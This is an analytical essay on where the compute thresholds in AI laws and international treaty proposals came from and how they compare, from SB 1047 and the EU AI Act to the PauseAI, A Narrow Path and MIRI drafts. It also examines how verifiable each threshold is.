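California's legislature had already borrowed the figure for an AI safety bill, SB 1047. The bill would at first have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with a state agency responsible for revising the threshold (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). It also required that the training compute cost more than $100 million, close to the estimate for such a run in *Frontier AI Regulation*. At Heim and Koessler's more optimistic estimate of $70 million, a model would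 have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to qualify. Heim and Koessler also cite evidence that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so two years later $100 million would buy nearly 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The cost condition would therefore have become the real threshold, which would have risen every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

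A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that mainly requires transparency and the reporting of serious incidents. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the cost condition. It also counts the compute a developer spends on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles a question Commerce's draft had left open. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, so the law uses company size in place of the earlier bill's cost condition.

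New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, combined the 10^26 threshold with the $100 million condition. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million, which partly closes the gap that the European rules leave for small models trained this way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law.

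Both states can require reports from private developers, but they cannot regulate the federal government. They therefore cannot require reports on a model that the Pentagon or an intelligence agency trains for itself, however much compute the training uses.

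## Treaty drafts of 2023 that set their own lower numbers

When Biden signed his order at the end of October 2023, at least three proposals for international limits on AI training were already in circulation. None of their figures matches the American 10^26 or the 10^25 that EU negotiators settled on in December, and all but one are lower than both. The figures were chosen with international rules in mind from the start, when there was no national law to copy.

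### Licences above 10^24 FLOP

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023), the earliest proposal, called for an International AI Organization that would certify governments rather than companies. It would check whether each country's regulator enforces agreed minimum standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities. Participating countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries AI chips.

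Each certified country would license the development and deployment of models trained with more than a threshold amount of compute, and Trager and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP. A company would describe its training method, data and hardware in advance, and the regulator would need a technical way to check that the run took place on the declared hardware. The country would also license large data centres, with a suggested threshold of more than 1,000 data-centre chips, and forbid them to rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

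Trager and colleagues introduce both figures with "e.g." and give no reason for either. The figures fit together reasonably well for 2023. A thousand A100s at 35% of peak take 106 days to perform 10^24 operations, so most runs that needed a licence would have taken place in a data centre that needed one too. But 334 H100s, well below the data-centre threshold, can do the same run in 100 days. Trager and colleagues suggest in a footnote that it may be better to measure data centres by total speed, and warn that developers might split a run between sites to stay under the limit.

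They expect the 10^24 figure to need adjusting as algorithms improve, but they say that to set it well, the international body would have to know how efficient the best algorithms are, which companies and governments want to keep secret. They suggest that regulators could estimate efficiency from a model's compute and test scores without seeing the algorithm, or that a state could recommend a new threshold without explaining why. Neither helps if a state keeps both the algorithm and the model secret. If its algorithm were ten times more efficient, it could use 10^23 FLOP to train a model that others need 10^24 FLOP to train, and the common threshold would not change.

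Trager and colleagues leave out AI that a state builds under its own authority for military or intelligence purposes. They expect serious risks to appear first in the private sector and military arms control to take longer. Their organisation would therefore audit how well a government regulates its companies, but wouldn't look for the government's own training runs. They don't say how small a violation it should be able to find. They suggest it could track where AI chips are and who owns them, which might later help regulate military AI.

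### A joint laboratory above 10^23 FLOP

Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) was public by October 2023, when *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) cited it as a related proposal. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the draft would let only an international Joint AI Safety Laboratory develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and would unconditionally ban development above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

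A few dozen H100s can perform 10^23 operations in 100 days. The US executive order used that figure as its threshold for biological models, and the European Commission uses it as a guide for identifying general-purpose ones. The EU requires some documentation from a company that trains a general-purpose model just above this threshold, whereas TAISC would prohibit the training.

Scholefield and colleagues give no reason for either figure. The upper one is slightly above outside estimates for GPT-4, so, judging only from the numbers, Bilge may have wanted the laboratory to go no further than the best model of the time. Scholefield and colleagues describe periodic updates to the thresholds as a common feature of the proposals. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter with a similar plan, calls for a procedure to lower the thresholds over time. It also calls for a joint laboratory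 and a commission to monitor compliance, but its list of core components specifies neither the thresholds nor the size of violation the commission should be able to detect. Scholefield and colleagues mention no detectable violation size in their account of TAISC's thresholds either.

### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, wrote *Taking control* for the governments about to meet at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *Taking control* cites the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which Miotti had drafted with Akash Wasil. The draft bans AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, and requires states to regulate those above a Danger Threshold, initially 10^21 FLOP. The ban covers the development, possession and use of both military and civilian systems. GPT-4's training compute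 was about twenty times the Moratorium Threshold, so the treaty would have banned a product already on sale.

The Danger Threshold is so low that a single H100 running at 35% of peak would reach it, at 10^21 FLOP, in 33 days, for about $1,400 at the rental price Heim and Koessler assume. Above that level, the draft requires developers and users to show that they follow appropriate rules, such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. Miotti's *Taking control* gives no figure for this threshold but sets a stricter standard. It would require developers to provide positive evidence that a system is safe, although Miotti admits that experts do not yet know how to do this. If regulators applied that standard from 10^21 FLOP, the Danger Threshold would in practice be a ban.

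Unlike Trager and colleagues, Miotti argues for the 10^24 figure, describing it as around the size of ChatGPT. Miotti cites Hans Moravec's 1998 forecast of when computers would match the brain's processing power, GPT-4's 90th-percentile score on the US bar exam, and AI company leaders' predictions that human-level AI was a few years away. Miotti adds that better algorithms make models more powerful for the same compute, and that the vast majority of AI development uses far less than 10^24 FLOP.

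These are reasons for a low cap, but none of them leads to 10^24 in particular. Moravec's forecast concerned processing power, which is a speed, and a training total is a different quantity. Miotti also writes that the frontier systems of 2023 were not yet powerful enough to pose extinction risks, so the cap contains a safety margin of at least a factor of twenty, measured from GPT-4, and the paper doesn't explain why the margin should be that size. (Miotti twice warns that AGI, meaning AI with human-level general ability, could emerge too early if the threshold is "too low", where the argument needs "too high".)

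Under the draft treaty, member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. They would still have to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would adjust the threshold and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Scholefield and colleagues note that Heim and Koessler think thresholds may need revising as often as every couple of months. A yearly meeting is slow by comparison, but a ban with a wide margin needs revising less often than a threshold meant to track the frontier.

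Of the three proposals, this one comes closest to setting a detection target. Each state must show that it can stop a training run before or immediately after it crosses the Moratorium Threshold. This sets a size (10^24 FLOP) and a deadline, but no probability of detection. The duty falls on the state where the run takes place, so it doesn't help if that state is hiding the run. For that case, the draft asks states to report their own "large concentrations" of advanced hardware and to accept verification that can also detect secret ones.

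The draft doesn't define a large concentration. To catch every violation of the cap, the definition would have to cover very small sites, since 334 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in 100 days, and 92, which fit in 12 standard servers, can do it in a year. Miotti thought monitoring was feasible because only a few major data centres were powerful enough for advanced AI development. That was reasonable for models like GPT-4, but a state could break this treaty with a much smaller facility.

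The draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers can train in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. On a literal reading, those operations don't count towards either threshold. A state could also argue that two 16-bit operations equal one 32-bit operation, which would double the number of 16-bit operations allowed in a run. The Commission's rule that every operation counts equally rules out both arguments.

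### Objections to the cap

When Wasil posted the draft online, a commenter pointed out that the reporting duty would be of little use without a definition of "large concentrations". The commenter also suspected that the promise to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally would discourage some countries from signing, and asked what negotiations to end an AI arms race would involve in practice. Wasil had already invited follow-up work to describe the compute limits in more detail, which partly concedes the complaint about definitions.

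The commenter's main objection was to the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), the only body that *Taking control* would allow to exceed the cap. The commenter argued that if models just above the cap are known to be safe, states will want to build them for their own purposes and will resent the exemption. But if nobody knows whether they are safe, building them in an international laboratory makes them no safer, because a system that escapes control is equally dangerous whoever built it. The commenter thought governments could accept a limit with no exceptions, but not one that reserved the dangerous work for a favoured group.

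In *Taking control*, Miotti argues that an international project with no competitors could take its time, and would work in closed facilities on an isolated network. This addresses racing and theft, but not the possibility that the project could lose control of its own model. The draft treaty is closer to the commenter's position because its ban has no exemption for a consortium, although the future agency would research highly powerful systems and could eventually lift the ban. TAISC has a joint laboratory but also applies a ceiling to it, which limits the risk the commenter described without removing it.

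Enforcement is also weak. Under the draft, states would report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council. Trager and colleagues had already argued against relying on the Council in such proposals, because referrals to it are highly politicised and it may respond too slowly to keep up with AI. They preferred trade restrictions, which each country can impose under its own laws. The United States and China, the two states most able to carry out a large training run in secret, are also permanent members of the Council and can veto its decisions.

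### Comparison with the laws

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed international agreements generally set lower thresholds than the EU Act, Biden's order and California's vetoed bill. They list 10^21 for Miotti and Wasil, 10^23 for Bilge, 10^24 for Trager and colleagues, and 10^25 for the campaign group PauseAI. All four are below the American figure. Three are below the European one, and PauseAI's equals it.

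The list uses the lowest threshold in each proposal, whatever that threshold triggers. Miotti and Wasil's ban starts at 10^24, not 10^21, and Bilge's unconditional ban starts at 2.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold. The EU would also look stricter if the list included the Commission's 10^23 guide figure for general-purpose models, published four months later. So the size of the gap depends on which thresholds one compares. The finding holds for the list but not for every later proposal, since Koopmanschap and Barten's review includes two bans that begin at 10^27. The consequences differ much more than the numbers do. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission and may then sell it, but under Miotti and Wasil's draft it could not legally possess the model.

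Scholefield and colleagues write that thresholds in legislation and high-profile proposals set a precedent for the international ones. Legislation can't have set a precedent for the three drafts of 2023, because the EU had no 10^25 threshold when they appeared and Trager and colleagues published their draft two months before Biden's order. The general approach may have come from an earlier research paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, since Trager and colleagues cite it for their definition of frontier AI. But their threshold is a hundred times lower than the 10^26 that paper used as an example.

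Miotti wanted one major country to first ban training above a set amount of compute, and its rules to then become the foundation for a treaty. Instead, the United States adopted a reporting duty in the same month, at a hundred times the cap Miotti recommended. The 10^24 ban reappeared in a 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), though no legislature had adopted a ban at that figure in the meantime. Treaty numbers could therefore plausibly have come from legislation only in proposals that use 10^25 or 10^26, and even there a matching figure does not prove copying.

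## Later proposals that use 10^25 or numbers near it

From December 2023, anyone drafting an international limit on AI training could take a number from a law. Several later proposals use 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU AI Act, and two mention 10^20 FLOP/s, which the US order applied to computing clusters. The matches suggest copying, but few drafters give a source for their numbers. One paper mentioned a figure only as an example, but a later table, which one of the paper's co-authors helped to compile, presented it as a ban.

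### Citation, illustration and match

The best evidence that a proposal borrowed its threshold from a law is a citation, where the drafters adopt the threshold and name the law as their reason for choosing it. Readers can then ask whether the legislators' reasons hold for a treaty. An illustration, where the drafters mention the number as an example of thresholds in use without adopting it, is weaker evidence because it shows only that they knew the number and thought it typical. The weakest evidence is a match, where a proposal has the same number as a law and gives no source.

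Proposals often share a threshold partly because drafters have few numbers to choose from. They nearly always pick a power of ten, and the plausible range for a limit on large models runs from about 10^23 to 10^27. Two drafters who picked from those five numbers at random would agree one time in five. Drafters may also have started from the same estimate of GPT-4's training compute, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A legislator who wanted to cover GPT-4 and a campaigner who wanted nobody to go beyond it could have arrived at 10^25 independently.

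Dates can sometimes rule borrowing out, as they do for the treaty drafts written before the EU's compromise text of December 2023.

### PauseAI and GPT-4

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues listed PauseAI's threshold as 10^25 FLOP, citing a 2024 version of its proposal. In the version dated 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) calls for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

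That wording is older than the European threshold. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and EU negotiators settled on 10^25 nearly nine months later. A campaigner could have turned the phrase into 10^25 using only GPT-4's estimated training compute. It isn't clear whether PauseAI added the figure before or after the EU deal. Scholefield and colleagues' list shows only that it had done so by March 2025.

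American law is a less likely source, because the American executive order then in force used 10^26, as did the California bill that Newsom had vetoed the month before. PauseAI did want individual governments to act immediately, especially those of the United States or California, where nearly all the leading companies are.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold also matches the phrase imperfectly. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP is over the threshold but probably used less compute than GPT-4, while a more efficient developer could train a better model than GPT-4 and stay below the threshold. By 4 February 2025, PauseAI had changed its headline to call for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems" (PauseAI, 2025), probably because other companies had caught up with GPT-4. By that April, outside estimates put about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. The systems covered by the new wording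 change as the frontier advances, much as they do under the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, so a fixed threshold of 10^25 fits the new wording less well than it fitted the old.

On this evidence PauseAI's figure is a match, and GPT-4 explains it at least as well as the AI Act does.

### How an example became a ban

The September 2025 white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* comes closer to the laws. Al Ramiah wrote it with seven others, including Koopmanschap and Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI. They want governments to make training above a critical amount of compute illegal and technically infeasible, through controls on chips, chip factories and cloud customers.

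The paper lists building on existing policy as one advantage of measuring compute, and names the EU Act and the former US order as examples. In the next paragraph, it notes that regulatory proposals "often cite" specific figures, such as 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling that triggers higher scrutiny when crossed. The paper doesn't mention 10^25 anywhere else. It otherwise leaves the threshold for an international body or a group of trusted states to set, and they would also certify the hardware that enforces it.

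Al Ramiah and colleagues use 10^25 as an illustration. They cite the laws as a reason to count operations, not to set the limit at 10^25. Their two example numbers match the European training figure and the American cluster figure, but could also have come from Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, another proposal the paper cites, which contains both.

Al Ramiah and colleagues openly borrow a procedure from the EU. They want regulators to be able to revise the threshold quickly, and they point to the Commission's power to change the EU figure by delegated act, without a full vote in Parliament. An expert panel would meet regularly to track models' scores on broad capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best, the panel would adjust the threshold. For instance, if 2 × 10^24 FLOP could achieve what once took 10^25, the panel might cut the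 threshold to a fifth, then lower it further as a safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

The panel would therefore use the power to lower the number, whereas Heim and Koessler think the EU Act supports raising it. The panel would also learn only from models that someone submits for testing, so a state with a much more efficient secret algorithm could train a dangerous model below the threshold without the panel learning that the threshold was out of date.

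In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 as this paper's "strict" threshold, above which an agreement prohibits the activity. But this paper's published text does not set a ban at 10^25. It attributes the figure to other people's proposals and ties it to scrutiny. By Koopmanschap and Barten's own definitions, a threshold that leads to licensing or monitoring is "regulated", so 10^25 would belong in that row if it belonged in the table at all. Their reading does have some support, since this paper aims to stop training above some threshold, "ceiling" is a natural word for a ban, and Koopmanschap, who helped write both works, may know what the group had in mind. They also leave out the 10^20 FLOP/s figure that this paper gives in the same sentence as 10^25.

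The change matters when counting how many groups support a ban at 10^25. PauseAI's proposal uses 10^25, and Barten listed that figure in March 2025 as one of Scholefield's co-authors. Meindertsma and Koopmanschap then co-wrote a paper noting that proposals often cite 10^25, and Koopmanschap and Barten later listed that paper in a table as proposing a ban at 10^25. A reader who found the figure in all these places might mistake them for independent judgements, but a handful of people produced them.

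### What the pause button would detect

Al Ramiah and colleagues explain in more detail how a chosen threshold would work. In their most ambitious design, each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. The processor would count the operations behind every intermediate result and send the count along with the result. Adding up these counts would give the total compute behind a finished model, even if thousands of chips had contributed. This design would suit a limit in FLOP well, but they expect the hardware to need several years of research.

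A simpler design would give each chip a budget of operations and require a new licence when it ran out. But a cap on each chip can't identify a large run by itself. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP over 100 days takes about 3,300 H100s at 35% of peak speed. Each performs about 3 × 10^21 operations, the same number as an H100 doing permitted work for 100 days at the same utilisation. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that a developer could split a large run into pieces that each stay under the cap, and they want cluster limits or central licence servers to catch this.

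All of this applies to chips that already have the controls. For a state that keeps chips outside the system, the paper proposes inspecting suspected facilities and briefly mentions possible monitoring by satellite and of energy use. It does not specify how large a hidden facility these methods should be able to find. When Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies of eight proposals, they listed no policy for finding hidden capacity under this one.

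### The thresholds in *How to Catch a GPU*

Koopmanschap and Barten chose eight proposals that describe enforcement or verification in substantial detail, which is presumably why they left out PauseAI's. Four of the eight give thresholds. MIRI's are the lowest, and all of them are below the European figure.

| Proposal | Ban on training | Licence or monitoring of training | Ban by processing speed | Licence or monitoring by processing speed |
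|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (in the paper, a trigger for scrutiny) | none | none | none |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, and any later change that increases capability | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

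Post-training here means further training after the main run. If the first row is read according to the proposal's own text, no proposal in the table bans training at 10^25. Two proposals use the number as a licensing threshold, which is closer than a ban to its role in EU law, although the EU requires notification rather than permission.

### A licence at 10^25 and a ban at 10^27

*A Narrow Path* (April 2025), by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* share the same pair of training thresholds. The lower one matches the EU Act. The upper one matches neither law, so at least that number must have come from elsewhere. It seems likelier that one proposal took the pair from the other, or that both drew on a common source, than that they arrived at it separately. For both compute and speed, the threshold for a ban is exactly one hundred times the threshold for a licence, which looks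 more like a convenient spacing than the result of separate calculations about danger.

Miotti's 2023 treaty draft with Wasil began regulation at 10^21 FLOP and set the ban at 10^24. *A Narrow Path* raised the lower threshold to 10^25, the same as the EU's, and the ban to 10^27. The change is consistent with Miotti having taken the lower number from the Act, but also with the old limits having become politically hopeless, since by April 2025 the 10^24 ban would have outlawed at least 30 existing models. The timing makes this match slightly stronger evidence of borrowing than PauseAI's, but it does not establish that Miotti took the figure from the Act.

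The timing is less informative for Aguirre's essay, since its first version dates from 2023. The essay also shares the figure 10^20 FLOP/s with the US order, but uses it to cap the speed of a finished model, while the order used it to decide which clusters owners had to report. If Aguirre took the number from the order, he used it for a different purpose.

One could defend a 10^27 threshold in 2025 as a ban on models that did not yet exist. Estimates that April put only two publicly available models above 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute behind frontier models doubles every six months. If that pace continued, compute would grow tenfold in about 20 months, and the ban would start to affect new models around the end of 2026. It would work much as the American threshold was meant to, except that it would prohibit models instead of requiring reports on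 them.

The lower threshold is harder for inspectors to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten define a compute threshold as the amount above which a violation becomes possible. Under both proposals, training a model with 10^25 FLOP and no licence is already a violation, so a regime that looked only for runs above 10^27 would miss unlicensed runs up to a hundred times smaller. At 35% of peak speed, a 10^27 run takes about 334,000 H100s for 100 days, which would be among the largest computing sites in the world. A 10^25 run takes about 3,300 over the same period, well below the 10,000 or so H100s at which Koopmanschap and Barten think open methods can still find most facilities that nobody has tried to hide.

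A company that trains without a licence is evading a regulator, but a government that trains a model in secret may control the regulator, and if licensing is national it can license itself. The ban at 10^27 would still apply to that government, but the licence requirement at 10^25 would restrain it only if an international body issued the licences or could inspect the runs.

If the 10^19 FLOP/s ban in *A Narrow Path* applies to the peak speed of a single cluster, as the American figure did, it is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. At 35% of peak, a cluster of that size could perform about 10^26 FLOP in a year and would need nine years to reach 10^27 FLOP, where the ban on training compute begins. For a year-long run on a single cluster, the speed limit is therefore roughly ten times stricter than the training-compute ban. It would also have prohibited the cluster on which Meta trained Llama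 3.1 405B, although the run itself would have needed only a licence.

That speed limit almost exactly matches the 10,000-H100 size just mentioned. Inspectors would therefore find it easier to enforce than the 10^25 licence, provided the violator built one large cluster and didn't conceal it. Of the three proposals listed with 10^25 in the table, *A Narrow Path* is the only one for which Koopmanschap and Barten list ways to search for hidden sites: satellite and aerial surveillance and power-consumption monitoring. For *Keep the Future Human* they list cryptographic proofs of what a developer trained, chip registries, kill-switches and licences, all of which depend on knowing where the chips are.

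### Verification papers without a number

The other four works in the review give no threshold. They are *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024), *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). Koopmanschap and Barten explain that these works focus on how to check compliance and do not set out complete agreements.

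Two of the four share an author with a treaty draft that does have numbers. Wasil and Miotti's 2023 draft used 10^24, and Scher is the lead author of the MIRI agreement. Both Wasil and Scher chose numbers when writing rules but left them out when writing about how to check compliance. This does no harm for much of what they discuss. A camera in a data centre or a re-run of a declared training job works on chips that inspectors already know about, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower threshold makes such checks costlier without defeating them. But whether a method for finding unknown sites works depends on the threshold, because a method that finds a large site may miss a small one.

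Scholefield and colleagues also give no number for the compute threshold in the abstract of their own treaty proposal, which is reproduced in a forum post titled *new ai safety treaty paper out*. The treaty would require rigorous oversight of development above the threshold. Audits would cover the models and the developers' information security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A reader who wanted a number for the threshold would have to decide whether to use the EU's.

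### Proposals of autumn 2026

In September 2026, a Greek press report on talks between American and Chinese experts used 10^25 FLOP as an illustration when summarizing the experts' framework. The framework is probably a pair of proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September.

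A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describes the proposals in some detail but mentions no compute threshold. Sisson wants only humans to be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes that neither country let AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons, and wants a military hotline for incidents involving AI. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* appears to be the original text, and its opening summary describes its subject as acceptable uses of AI in national security. If this is the framework behind the Greek summary, the 10^25 figure most likely came from the journalist.

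A training threshold would have suited the red lines poorly, because they concern what a military system may do on its own, and a state could break them with a small model as easily as with a large one. Jiang wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different degree of autonomy. A limit in FLOP has the same problem if states count operations differently.

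*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 2026), by researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere, discusses how to turn the aims of AI governance into concrete claims that the other side can check. It groups the methods for checking them into oversight, proof and infrastructure. One example of such a claim is that no training run exceeded a given number of FLOP, but the abstract does not specify a number. The paper describes the methods as varying in maturity and leaves practical arrangements to further research and testing.

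The two governments have less immediate need for a compute threshold than the researchers do. Neither has publicly endorsed Sisson and Jiang's proposals, and the official AI dialogue the governments agreed to in September has no enforcement or verification mechanisms, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

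## The MIRI draft agreement and its 10^24 ban

The lowest thresholds in Koopmanschap and Barten's table come from a draft agreement by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods. Its drafters justify the thresholds by the danger, not existing law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which MIRI published in November 2025, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. An undated and apparently earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds.

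### The rules

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Each state promises neither to conduct nor to permit such a run, so the ban covers defence ministries as well as companies. The EU AI Act and Trager and colleagues' proposal both exclude military programmes.

The draft requires a state to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance to the coalition's technical body, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must then both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, which is meant to exclude algorithms developed in breach of the draft's separate ban on research towards superintelligence. Training below 10^22 FLOP is exempt from these requirements. At 35% of peak performance and Heim and Koessler's rental price, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000,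 so the two governments would be deciding on projects that a university department could pay for.

Models that exist when the agreement starts stay legal, but nobody may give them more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Many of these have openly published weights. No treaty could stop people from using those models, but Scher and colleagues think one could stop large modifications to them. The definitions leave unclear whether the post-training limit applies to each run or to a model's total, although inspectors would have to approve each run above 10^22 FLOP and could notice a series.

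The hardware rule would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. States would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared facilities and would update their register of chips at least every 90 days.

The draft also closes the gap in Miotti and Wasil's 32-bit definition of FLOP. A developer counts either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts as one and a 32-bit operation as two.

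Crossing one of these limits has much graver consequences than crossing the European threshold, which only creates a presumption about what a model can do. Under the draft, the coalition presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Other states may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military operations against the facility. Under the dispute procedure, the accused state has five days to respond to an inquiry. Given these consequences, a threshold that is too low could lead states into a confrontation over a harmless model.

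### The argument from danger

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the draft's numbers. It gives the usual reason for counting compute, that nobody can test a model before it exists, and adds that by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. MIRI wants the threshold to allow the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. Its main difficulty is locating that point, because nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research without people.

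Scaling laws don't show how much compute superintelligence would take. They predict a model's loss, and someone would still have to work out what a given loss means for real abilities. They also hold only for fixed algorithms and data of fixed quality, and both are improving quickly. MIRI concludes that the world should behave like a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but has almost no idea how far away it is. It describes its thresholds as gambles that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough for superintelligence with the algorithms that exist when the agreement starts, and that 10^22 FLOP isn't enough even with whatever algorithms people develop illegally afterwards.

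Current models may also be close to some of the dangerous capabilities. MIRI cites AI companies' statements that they can't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, anecdotal evidence that AI is speeding up work inside the companies, and OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The team worries most about automated research because a ban on research would be harder to verify if many people had an AI that could do the research.

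The remaining reason is that MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one or two years after the draft was written, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. A run of 10^24 at the start of the agreement would then match a 2025 run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 in capability. MIRI adds that newer data suggest a much faster trend.

The ban is set at about a hundredth of the compute used to train the largest public models of April 2025. Delay accounts for a factor of three to nine, and caution about where the danger begins accounts for the remaining factor of 11 to 33. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead, two years of progress would account for the entire hundredfold gap, leaving no margin for caution.

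MIRI doesn't make this calculation, and none of its reasons points specifically to 10^24. The fog argument supports stopping well short of the frontier, but it would support 10^23 just as well. MIRI calls the figures its current best guess and says it isn't tied to them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) also recommends a conservative approach, because governments may be unable to tell when they are about to lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett helped write the draft agreement, so this isn't independent support.

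The coalition could correct a threshold set at the wrong level. The head of its technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto. The technical body would follow progress partly by testing models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but these tests would not reveal an algorithm that a state keeps secret.

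### Models just above the ban

DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI uses both to show that its ban falls a little below models that were close to the frontier in 2025. Both are under the EU threshold, so their training compute alone doesn't oblige the developers to notify the Commission. Under the draft, nobody could train another model with that much compute. MIRI estimates that a training run at the ban's threshold costs around a million dollars.

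MIRI also writes that it doesn't think today's frontier models are dangerous in the relevant sense, so it knowingly proposes to ban the training of models it considers safe. It acknowledges that someone worried about job losses might want to stop AI from improving at all, but its own aim is only to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems. It hopes such systems would have to be much more capable than today's best models, but because it doesn't know how much more, it recommends a limit below the frontier.

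Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and the 1991 START treaty as precedents for setting limits below what the parties already had. Those treaties required the parties to scrap warships and retire warheads. The draft would require less, since people could keep using every existing model, including those trained with far more compute than the ban allows. The technical body could also authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars. These exceptions would make the ban less restrictive, but they also mean that a large run at a declared site isn't proof of a violation.

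### The price in verification

MIRI accepts that a higher threshold would be easier to monitor. It says a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000, but that it chose not to give this much priority. It also concedes that the 16-chip limit for unregistered clusters "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

The two limits are meant to reinforce each other. Someone who keeps to 16 H100s and stays out of the register should need so long to reach 10^24 FLOP that the attempt is impractical. MIRI gives the time as 730 days, which Scher and colleagues say assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. An H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so 16 of them at half speed perform 1.58 × 10^16. At that rate, 10^24 operations take 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 731 days, which matches MIRI's figure.

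| Arithmetic and share of peak | Time for 10^22 FLOP | Time for 10^23 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 50% | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2.0 years |
| 8-bit, 35% | 10 days | 104 days | 2.9 years |
| 16-bit, 50% | 15 days | 146 days | 4.0 years |
| 16-bit, 35% | 21 days | 209 days | 5.7 years |

Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic, and the other rows support this. The ban on training from scratch is therefore fairly safe from anyone who stays within the hardware limit. The post-training ban is vulnerable, because an unregistered cluster of legal size could put 10^23 FLOP into an existing model in about ten weeks. MIRI doesn't discuss this case. The same cluster could reach 10^22 FLOP, the limit above which a run needs approval, in a week.

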